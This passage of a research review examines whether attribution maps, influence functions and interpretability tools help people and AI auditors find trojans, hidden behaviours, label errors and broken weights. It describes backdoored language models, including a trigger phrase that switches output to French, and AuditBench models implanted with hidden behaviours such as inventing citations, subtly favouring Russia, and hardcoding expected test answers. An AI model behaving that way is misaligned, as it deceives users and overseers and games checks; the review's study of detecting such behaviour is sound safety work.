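However, the strongest trojans were not always the easiest to find. The four secret triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images, but two teams still identified all of them. The style triggers worked on at least 82% of images, but people could not identify them. How easily people can recognise a trigger seems to matter as well as how strongly the model responds to it.

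### High attribution without control

Someone can find the part of a model that responds to a trigger and still be unable to disable the trojan. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this in Gaperon, a family of language models with a harmless trojan. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the internal features responsible for the switch.

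As part of this work, they calculated an attribution for each feature:

A = h × ∂M/∂h

Here h is the feature's activation, and M measures how strongly the model favours a French next word over an English one. The formula is gradient × input, applied to a feature inside the model instead of a pixel or a word. It estimates how much M would fall if the feature were absent.

In the last layer of the larger model, three features associated with the trigger had high attributions, each ranking among the 20 highest-scoring features on at least 68% of the prompts. But removing all three did not stop the model from writing French, which it did on 71% of triggered prompts before the removal and 77% afterwards. Strengthening the features on ordinary English prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. By contrast, removing features halfway through the network cut the share of French continuations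 from 82% to 3% in the most successful case.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that the signal from the trigger has largely turned into ordinary French output by the last layer. If so, the three features reflect the switch to French rather than cause it. The features' attributions could still be correct, because they estimate a feature's effect on the scores for the next word, while the removal test measured the language of a continuation of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). But deleting these features would not have disabled the trojan.

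High attribution also did little to narrow the search, because across 31 layers, 63 of the 80 features associated with the trigger ranked among the top 20 by attribution on at least half of the prompts. One feature halfway through the network separated triggered prompts from other text without error, but removing it and the other leading candidates did not affect the French output.

These attributions scored features inside the model. Marking three odd Latin words in the prompt would be a simpler task for an attribution method, but it would require already having a prompt that contained them.

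### An AI investigator in place of people

Some hidden behaviours have no single trigger to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools for uncovering 14 such behaviours in 56 language models, including inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Its interpretability tools read or change the activity inside a model, and none scores the words of a prompt, so AuditBench does not test input attribution.

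Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model in place of a human auditor. It chats with the model, uses an extra tool if given one, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeds if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated openings | 58.0% |
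| Sampling of user messages with generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Setting the start of the reply, with generated examples | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to the inside of the model. In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering in a chat. In the version that scored 58.0%, another AI wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time, and the investigator read all the continuations. When the investigator wrote the openings itself, text completion was no better than chat alone.

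Sparse autoencoders generally gave little benefit, as did the logit lens, which translates activity in a middle layer into the words it would predict. One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, on which the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but text completion with generated openings succeeded in 15 of 16 on the same model.

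Tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the investigator, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. For example, it never tried the plain version of text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. Other tools produced misleading evidence. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the investigator wasted time pursuing.

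The investigator could also miss the meaning of the right evidence, as people can with a correct attribution map. One model hardcoded the expected test answers when it was given impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The success rates are generous in one respect, because wrong guesses weren't penalised and every model had a hidden behaviour. They don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. The gains were also uneven. On the hardest group of 14 models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer tool that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. It beat all the earlier tools on AuditBench.

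*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test of input attribution. The team made 720 small language models that answered yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as the details of a car for sale. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's answers to new descriptions.

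Some of the models truthfully explained their answers when asked, and reading those explanations worked at least as well as any tool. When models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a method for tracing circuits inside the model did not reliably help. The gradient scores tended to reflect whether a field affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which field it was and what value it had.

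The task suited attribution because every description contained all ten fields, including the ones that mattered. Someone searching for a trojan without an input that contains the trigger doesn't have that advantage. Karvonen and colleagues caution that results on implanted behaviours can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would also help with natural ones.

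## Finding mislabelled training data and broken weights

Suppose someone labels a photograph of a dog as a bird before training. The error is in the label, which exists only in the training set. An attribution map describes how the trained model responds to one input, and the label is not part of that input. A map that correctly highlights the dog's head therefore gives no sign that the label was wrong. The model may still learn to call this photograph a dog, but the wrong label may contribute to mistakes on other photographs.

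### The same image with the right and the wrong label

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after flipping the labels of 10% of its training images. Its accuracy on test images was 88%, compared with 94% for a network trained on correct labels. For each mislabelled image, they compared the map from the network trained with flipped labels with the map from a network that had trained on the image's correct label. They reasoned that if the two maps looked alike, the attribution method was unlikely to help find the error. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, and they concluded that the methods might be ineffective for finding mislabelled images.

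As in the tag test, these scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. The relevant one here is how similar the two networks' maps are for images with unchanged labels. A high score can mean little, since even the networks trained on clothing and on digits produced VarGrad maps of the same pictures with an SSIM of 0.92.

The network may also have failed to learn the wrong label and treated the image much as the other network does, in which case the maps should match. Its training accuracy was about 93%. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network reproduced at least a third of them but could have failed to learn the rest. Even where it learned the wrong label, it may have used the same parts of the dog to reach the wrong answer. The gradient maps showed absolute values, so the dog's head could look equally important whether it counted towards "dog" or "bird".

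Someone looking for label errors usually has only one network and thousands of images. Once they look at a photograph of a dog labelled "bird", they can see the mistake without a map. The hard part is deciding which images to inspect, and a map of a single image doesn't help with that.

### Resetting the weights

Broken weights are a fault in the model itself, so they should change a map of the model's output. Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced the trained weights of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, with random ones, working from the last layer to the first. At each stage they compared the maps with the originals.

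As in the earlier experiment with random weights, maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers reset the later layers. The same was true of PatternNet, PatternAttribution and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods all change how a signal passes back through the network, in ways that favour positive values. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf that the calculation in such methods converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every signal into a multiple of one fixed pattern. The map therefore looks the same, except for its overall strength, whatever signal comes back from the later layers.

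Failing the weights test is much more serious than failing the label test, because failure is evidence that a method is wrong only if the task requires something the method is supposed to compute. A gradient map can be correct without revealing anything about the training labels. Guided Backpropagation's failure on the weights test is evidence of a flaw, because its maps are meant to explain an output that depends on layers the maps do not reflect.

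### People judged by the predictions

The 54 people who rated dog-breed classifiers in the 2020 user study also saw models with these two bugs. The researchers reset the last layer of one model and randomised all the training labels for the other, instead of flipping 10% of them. Participants firmly rejected both models, but they mostly cited the models' wrong predictions and rarely mentioned the maps.

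For the model with random labels, the paper reports median ratings of 1 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 1 with Integrated Gradients, where 1 means "definitely not" ready to sell. An appendix gives a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad, which is impossible with a median of 2 on a scale that starts at 1. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients may be swapped, but the ratings are low either way.

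The result is weak evidence about ordinary label errors. A model trained on random labels gets most breeds wrong, and anyone who knows the breeds will notice. The bird and dog network with 10% of its labels flipped was still right 88% of the time, so the label errors would have been much harder to notice from its predictions. Participants also had to decide whether to sell the model, not which training labels to correct.

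Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they could already recognise dogs. The study had also given them a short guide to the breeds. It is unclear whether people would rely on predictions in a field they know nothing about, where they couldn't tell a wrong prediction from a right one.

### Scoring training examples instead of pixels

Some methods attribute a prediction to the examples the model trained on, which is closer to what a search for label errors requires. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it and retrain the model, but doing this for every example would take far too long. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining:

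1. Give a training example z a little extra weight, ε, in the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to minimise.
2. Estimate how the model's parameters would shift. The shift is −εH⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and reflects how strongly the rest of the data resists the shift.
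3. Combine this with the gradient of the loss on a test example, which gives the influence of z on that example: I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Removing z from a set of n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n.

To look for label errors, Koh and Liang estimated each training example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. This self-influence estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if it had not trained on it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a 2025 review, explains why self-influence tends to be large for wrong labels. The rest of the data supports a correct label, so the model would do well on that example anyway, but it has to adjust its parameters to fit a wrong one.

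For example, suppose a model gives the same number θ for every input, and its five training labels are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, where the 1 is a mistake. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the best θ is the average label, 0.2, and H is 1.

| Example removed | Estimated rise in its loss | Actual rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 0s | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| The 1 | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The estimates are too low because removing one example out of five is not a tiny change. But the ranking is right, because the mislabelled example scores 16 times as high as the others by either measure.

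Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter. They flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails, trained a simple linear classifier, and simulated a reviewer who checked the emails in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss, or checking in random order. The simulated reviewer never missed an error, so the experiment measured the quality of the ranking, not how well people would use it.

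Another of their experiments shows that influential training examples can reveal a problem that is hard to spot in a list of important features. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, but kept only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children. Its weights did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

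### How reliable are the estimates?

Influence functions rest on assumptions that hold for simple linear classifiers but not for most neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of removing a training example and training further. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for a 50-layer network. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images. The retraining results were also noisy. Training the ImageNet model a little longer without removing any examples changed the loss on one test image by 0.68.

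Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence function estimates are "accurate answers to a different question". Retraining from scratch shows what the model would have been like without an example. In neural networks, influence functions come closer to showing how the existing model would change if the example counted for less while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values. The estimates matched this quantity well on a wide range of tasks, and Bae and colleagues argue that it is still suitable for finding mislabelled examples. This is the different-questions view applied to training examples instead of pixels.

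Influence scores can therefore predict the effects of retraining poorly and still rank wrong labels near the top. In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues applied self-influence to their own mislabelling test. For 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set, whereas a random order would require checking about half. They call the result promising but preliminary.

Results depend heavily on the data. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled 20% of handwritten nines as fours, then scored each training image by its average influence on the test images the network got wrong. One cut-off flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, where they changed 20% of the positive diagnoses to negative, the scores of wrong and correct labels overlapped much more. In one example,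 three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels, compared with at most two expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the weaker result may be partly due to their shortcut of calculating H for only the last layer.

How well influence scores find errors also depends on the type of error. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) used TracIn, which adds up an example's influence during training. Self-influence was the best of four scores at finding random label errors, but it did worse when errors were rare or affected only one class. This is a serious limitation, because a hospital that keeps missing the same disease would produce errors in only one class. None of the four scores reliably found images that did not belong in the data, such as clothing among handwritten digits.

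*MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses a recent method that calculates influence exactly for one training run, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. The paper checks the predictions by retraining, and their accuracy depends on how the model was trained. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

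People may also misinterpret the right training examples. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked 349 people to rate a network's readings of handwritten digits. Some saw the three nearest training images, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. With these examples, people rated the network's mistakes as slightly more correct, at 1.82 instead of 1.62 on a five-point scale in one experiment and 1.40 instead of 1.24 in another. Ratings of correct readings did not change. When the network reads a 6 as a 0, for instance, the examples may be badly written 0s that look like 6s, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Some participants may have understood the cause of the error and been more forgiving as a result.

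### Which part of the training image?

A list of influential images still leaves people to work out what the model learned from each one. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine the two kinds of attribution. They first score how similarly a training image and a test image would pull on the model's parameters:

S = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

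A high score S means that training on one image should also reduce the loss on the other. The gradient of S with respect to each pixel of the training image gives a map of which parts of that image affect its score for this test image.

The researchers tested the new method on a network trained to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network often mistook sheep for cows in the test pictures, which had no square. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in a misclassified picture. The new method picked out training pictures of sheep with the square, and its maps highlighted the square. As the researchers added the square to more of the training pictures, accuracy on sheep fell and the maps gave the square more weight. This suggests that the maps reflected what the network had learned, and not just how much a red square stands out.

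Bacha and George also checked the maps by altering training images. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels, trained the network on that image for one step, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead.

The method could help with label errors too, since it can rank training images by how much they contributed to a mistake. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, one of the most harmful training images contained both animals, and the map highlighted the dog. But Bacha and George did not test the method on deliberately mislabelled images or check whether people could use the maps to correct a data set.

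## Why a correct map may still not help

Even a map that correctly highlights a spurious feature is useful only if the person looking at it reaches the right verdict. For a map to lead someone to reject an X-ray classifier that depends on a hospital tag, five links have to hold:

1. The map reflects what the model computes, so it highlights the tag.
2. The person looks at the map closely enough to notice.
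3. The person reads the highlighting as meant, as a sign that the tag affected the output.
4. The person infers a rule, such as "the classifier treats this tag as evidence of pneumonia".
5. The person acts on the rule by rejecting the classifier.

If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time. A study that records only the final verdict can't show which link failed. Researchers can rule out a bad attribution method as the cause of a failure by using an oracle explanation, an artificial map designed to point to the right answer.

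### Maps that contain the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested an oracle explanation alongside SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The 42 participants all had some machine learning experience, and each did two tasks.

In the first task, participants chose between two classifiers meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one correctly, but for the other they had labelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks as trains and buses, so it often mistook cars for trains or buses. Participants studied 32 example images with both models' predictions, then answered 15 questions. Twelve were about which model was more likely to be right about a particular image, and three were about which one a company should use at a station.

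In the second task, participants saw the correctly trained classifier's prediction for an image and judged whether blurring a large rectangle in the image would change the prediction.

In the first task, if a model reported a train or bus, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangle if the picture had no vehicle. Otherwise the map highlighted some other object. When the two models agreed, the more confident one had the brighter map. Comparing the maps therefore always showed which model to choose for that image. In the second task, the oracle gave only a general idea of how the model behaved.

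One group saw no maps. The other six saw one type of map, either with the examples only or with the test images too. Each group had five to seven people.

| Maps seen | Choosing a model | p | Predicting the effect of blur | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 67.8% ± 9.71 | – | 56.9% ± 11.5 | – |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% ± 9.11 | 0.074 | 65.3% ± 12.3 | 0.459 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% ± 8.92 | 0.906 | 63.1% ± 10.4 | 0.438 |
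| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% ± 9.31 | 0.518 | 54.2% ± 11.6 | 0.740 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 0.010 | 63.3% ± 11.2 | 0.398 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% ± 9.79 | 0.875 | 58.3% ± 11.5 | 0.867 |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% ± 8.93 | 0.249 | 68.1% ± 10.8 | 0.171 |

Im and colleagues made six comparisons per task, so they required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.0083. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference from the control group at least as large as the one observed if the maps had no effect. None of the maps, including the oracle, met this threshold.

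### How large a benefit could the study have missed?

This looks like strong evidence against maps, since even a map that contained the answer did not significantly help. But the reported intervals show how large a benefit would have had to be to count. Each interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. For choosing a model, the standard error is therefore 9.71 ÷ 1.96 = 4.95 points in the control group and 8.93 ÷ 1.96 = 4.56 points in the group that had the oracle throughout. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

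√(4.95² + 4.56²) ≈ 6.7 points

To meet the significance threshold of p = 0.0083, the difference had to reach 2.64 standard errors, or about 18 points. The observed gain was 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 21. If the oracle's true benefit were 10 points, a study of this size would detect it about one time in eight. The true benefit would have to be about 23 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

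Even these figures probably overstate the precision of the results. The intervals match a calculation that treats each group's 90 answers as independent, but those answers came from six people answering 15 questions each. Someone who misunderstands the maps may get many questions wrong for the same reason.

Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it could easily have missed fairly large ones. It could also have missed harm. People who had SmoothGrad maps throughout scored 18.9 points below the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

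The participants' written descriptions of the models seem more favourable to the oracle. Five of the 12 people who saw oracle maps (41.7%) mentioned the faulty model's false alarms on cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six people in the control group (16.7%). Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but the difference could be due to chance. If the oracle had no effect and six of the 18 people would have mentioned the false alarms anyway, at least five of those six would be in the oracle group about 31% of the time.

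### Do people look?

Someone who barely glances at an explanation can't learn much from it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and usually an explanation of it, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the people who were shown that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

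The figure exaggerates how often people ignore explanations, because the check was in the easiest question and the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice. The researchers also later thought they had hidden the check too well. The explanations were text and bar charts about a table of data, so a bright patch on an image might be harder to miss.

People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital tag, may still be right about most patients. A doctor who agrees with its diagnosis has little reason to study the map, even if the map clearly highlights the tag.

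Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations made people look more at the AI's advice and less at the shift plan.

### Do they read the map as meant?

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people interpret highlighted words. The study showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded red according to a random importance score. For each sentence, workers rated how important one word was to the model, from 1 to 7.

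The shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly understood it. But with the same shading, they rated short words as less important and words in short sentences as more important. They also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that they confused what mattered to the model with what would matter to them. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Someone who rates words this way could miss a spurious feature, since it can seem unimportant too.

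The effect of word length appeared again in a German version of the study and in one that used Integrated Gradients scores. The effect of positive and negative words was not significant with Integrated Gradients, so it is less certain.

People can also read the scores correctly but misunderstand what they measure. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored credit applications. All nine could tell from SHAP scores which features had raised or lowered an applicant's result, but four also assumed that the scores showed what would happen if a feature's value changed. One concluded that three features' values must be too low because they had counted against the applicant. SHAP scores do not show this, because a feature can also lower a result by being too high. Two correct attributions may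 therefore seem to conflict because someone misunderstands what one of them measures.

### Can they work out the rule?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this step with 200 people, about 50 per group. Each trial showed a jagged line with random peaks and valleys. The researchers had added another peak of similar size if the line was in class A, or another valley if it was in class B. A heat map marked where the added feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants predicted which class an AI would choose. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew exactly how correct each map was. They made some maps less correct by shifting the highlighting sideways.

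After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted 20 more classes without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Highlighting that covered the real feature | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With fully correct maps, some participants became very accurate while others stayed close to guessing. Most people, including some who predicted well, could not describe the rule, though it was simple once seen. Correctness still mattered, because participants were much less accurate when only 70% of the highlighting was in the right place. The drop in accuracy between fully correct and 85% correct maps was not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness metrics did not predict how useful maps were, but they compared maps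 from different methods, which also differed in other ways.

Maps may even distract people from a simple pattern. In the examples for the blurring task, the classifier never changed its answer from "absent" to "present". Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, compared with three of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the people with maps predicted the effects of blurring no less accurately, so some may have noticed the pattern without writing it down.

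### Do they act on it?

People act on highlighting when the task is simple. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people checked images for faults with an AI's help. Highlighting the suspected fault reduced errors by 14.3% when the AI had correctly detected one, but misplaced highlights increased errors by 10.2%. In this task, the highlighted spot was the thing to inspect. Someone judging a model must also decide whether the model was right to use that spot, as the clinicians shown a biased model's heat maps had to. AI investigators can also fail to use good evidence, as AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap shows.

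Irrelevant information can make people less critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. One group saw each candidate's details, the prediction and a note about who had built the system. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts of the training data and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it explained how the model worked.

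The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. It also reported more trust than the group with the least information. Nobody fully identified the rule. The study shows that the other charts on a dashboard can increase trust in a bad model, but it didn't test whether people would ignore a correct attribution. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have pointed to race and gender.

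### Would training or better displays fix this?

There is some evidence that these failures reflect inexperienced users and poor design. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), people predicted a model's decisions from tables of five features. Those who had practised with attributions generally did better than those who had not, even when they no longer had the attributions. The display mattered too. When the scores showed only how important each feature was, people's answers in 22% to 35% of sessions best fitted a strategy that ignored the scores. When the scores also showed which decision each feature favoured, the answers fitted a strategy of adding up the scores. But people can work out the model's decision this way without learning why a feature matters. The study also excluded 165 people who failed a simple comprehension test, about a third of those who took it.

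Teaching people with chosen examples may also help. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that people tend to assume an AI will classify images as they would. Showing people these examples together with maps reduced this tendency, but that comparison does not show how much the maps contributed.

Changing the format has had mixed results. Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, which removed the effect of word length but not most of the other distortions. Spillner and colleagues found that bar charts and written explanations made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer than no explanation did. When they disagreed with the AI, people without AI experience who read written explanations switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

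Showing several explanations side by side did not reliably help either. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, one person misread a chart, saw that the SHAP scores seemed to agree, and became more confident in the mistake. An ordinary chatbot that supplied further explanations often failed to correct such misunderstandings. The researchers then built a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not answer their question, explained why, and offered one that could. In an online study with 316 people, this second chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. The study did not test whether it also helps people find faults in a model.

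## What can be proved about attributions and spurious features

Better training and displays can help people only if the attribution scores contain the information they need. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that the scores may lack this information for some questions. Their theorem covers some attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It implies that no way of interpreting these methods' scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

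### Four models, two scores

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let x be the brightness of a hospital tag on an X-ray, where 0 means no tag and 1 is the tag's actual brightness. Someone wants to know whether a slightly fainter tag would change the output, and has an Integrated Gradients score with reference input 0. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Score at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 0.9 | Responds to a small change? |
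|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 0 for every x | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tent: 2x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − 2x | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |

Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 1. The slope of min(2x, 1) is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1, the same as for the straight line. The tent's slopes of 2 and −2 cancel, so it scores 0, the same as a model that ignores the tag. Scores of 1 and 0 are therefore each compatible with either answer.

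### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A rule h takes the scores and gives the probability of answering "yes, the model responds". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" among all the models that do respond.
- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of a correct "no" among all the models that don't.

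Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1.

Now suppose a rule says "yes" 80% of the time when the score is 1. It is right about the model x 80% of the time, but right about min(2x, 1) only 20% of the time. Its sensitivity is at most 0.8 and its specificity at most 0.2. The same reasoning works for any other percentage, so

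specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and random guessing already achieves this limit. Considering more models can't raise either number, because each is a minimum over all the models.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's output for the reference input, or minus the model's average output over the reference if the reference is a distribution. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the scores for each model.

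Completeness makes the scores depend on the model's outputs far from the input. Suppose two models use only the tag's brightness, and half of the SHAP reference distribution lies within the range of brightness that the question is about. Model A outputs 1 throughout that range and 0.4 elsewhere. Model B varies within the range, outputs 1 for the actual X-ray, averages 0.8 over the range, and outputs 0.6 elsewhere. Both models average 0.7 over the whole distribution, so the tag's score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for both. Only Model B responds to brightness within the range, but the outputs outside it offset that difference in the score.

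The example relies on two assumptions, and the theorem needs more general versions of both. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the reference must lie at least partly outside the range that the question is about. If the question is how the output at x = 1 differs from the output at x = 0, Integrated Gradients with reference input 0 answers it exactly.

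### Gradients and typical models

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds when the changes are small enough. In the table, the gradients at x = 1 are 1, 0, 0 and −2, so they distinguish the models that respond from those that don't.

How small the step must be depends on how quickly the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of x, a step of δ changes the output by f′(x)δ, give or take at most Lδ²/2. The gradient therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly whenever |δ| is below 2|f′(x)|/L. For a trained network, L is usually unknown and may be large. Removing a tag altogether is a large change, and the gradient misses its effect when the output has saturated, as in min(2x, 1).

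Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, because a worst-case theorem would matter less if the models it describes were rare. They show that for one simple family of models, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. A function with two straight pieces shows how this can happen. Its slope is a between 0 and 0.5 and b between 0.5 and 1, with both drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The Integrated Gradients score is (a + b)/2, but the effect of a small change at x = 1 depends only on b. The signs disagree when a and b have opposite signs and a is larger in size, which happens ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. With ten equal pieces and normally distributed slopes, the figure rises to about 40%, because the last piece contributes less to the total.

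To test trained networks as well as random slopes, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They then changed the networks' inputs and checked whether the networks behaved as the attributions implied. On images, every method they tested was close to guessing, including methods that the theorem doesn't cover. This is some evidence that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in networks that people would train.

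### How much the theorem rules out

"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, so a rule can fit that description and still be useful. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sets out what a score of zero proves under different methods. Integrated Gradients gives a feature a score of zero if the model ignores that feature everywhere on the path from the reference input to the actual input. But a zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature along the path, because effects there can cancel, as they do for the tent.

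A non-zero score therefore proves that the model uses the feature somewhere on the path. Someone who says "the model uses the tag" whenever the score isn't zero will never be wrong about a model that ignores the tag, so the rule's specificity is 100%. Its sensitivity is 0%, because it always misses the tent. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the same as for someone who always says "no", but the person with the scores still learns something about every model with a non-zero score. In practice the guarantee is weak, because most pixels typically get a non-zero score in a deep network and the question is which ones matter.

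The theorem is also compatible with maps that help people. In the study by Colin and colleagues, Integrated Gradients maps significantly improved people's predictions of the leaf classifier's outputs. A trained classifier may not resemble the worst model in its class, and the participants also had the photographs and their knowledge of leaves. But the theorem rules out a guarantee that reading the scores the same way will work for the next model.

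The image experiments treated single pixels as features, but a hospital tag covers hundreds of pixels that appear together. A network may barely respond to a change in any one of them and still depend on the tag. Poor predictions about single pixels therefore don't show that an attribution map's total over the whole tag is wrong.

For a whole tag, completeness can even be an advantage. If the reference input is the same X-ray with the tag erased, only the tag's pixels differ between the two images, so every other pixel scores zero and the tag's scores add up to exactly the effect of erasing it. But subtracting the classifier's output on one image from its output on the other gives the same number without a map.

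The theorem's definition of "spurious" is also narrow. It covers only the model's behaviour, specifically whether the output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. No calculation on the model can show whether the feature has a real connection to the task, as a tumour does and a tag doesn't, because that depends on medical facts.

### Querying the model instead

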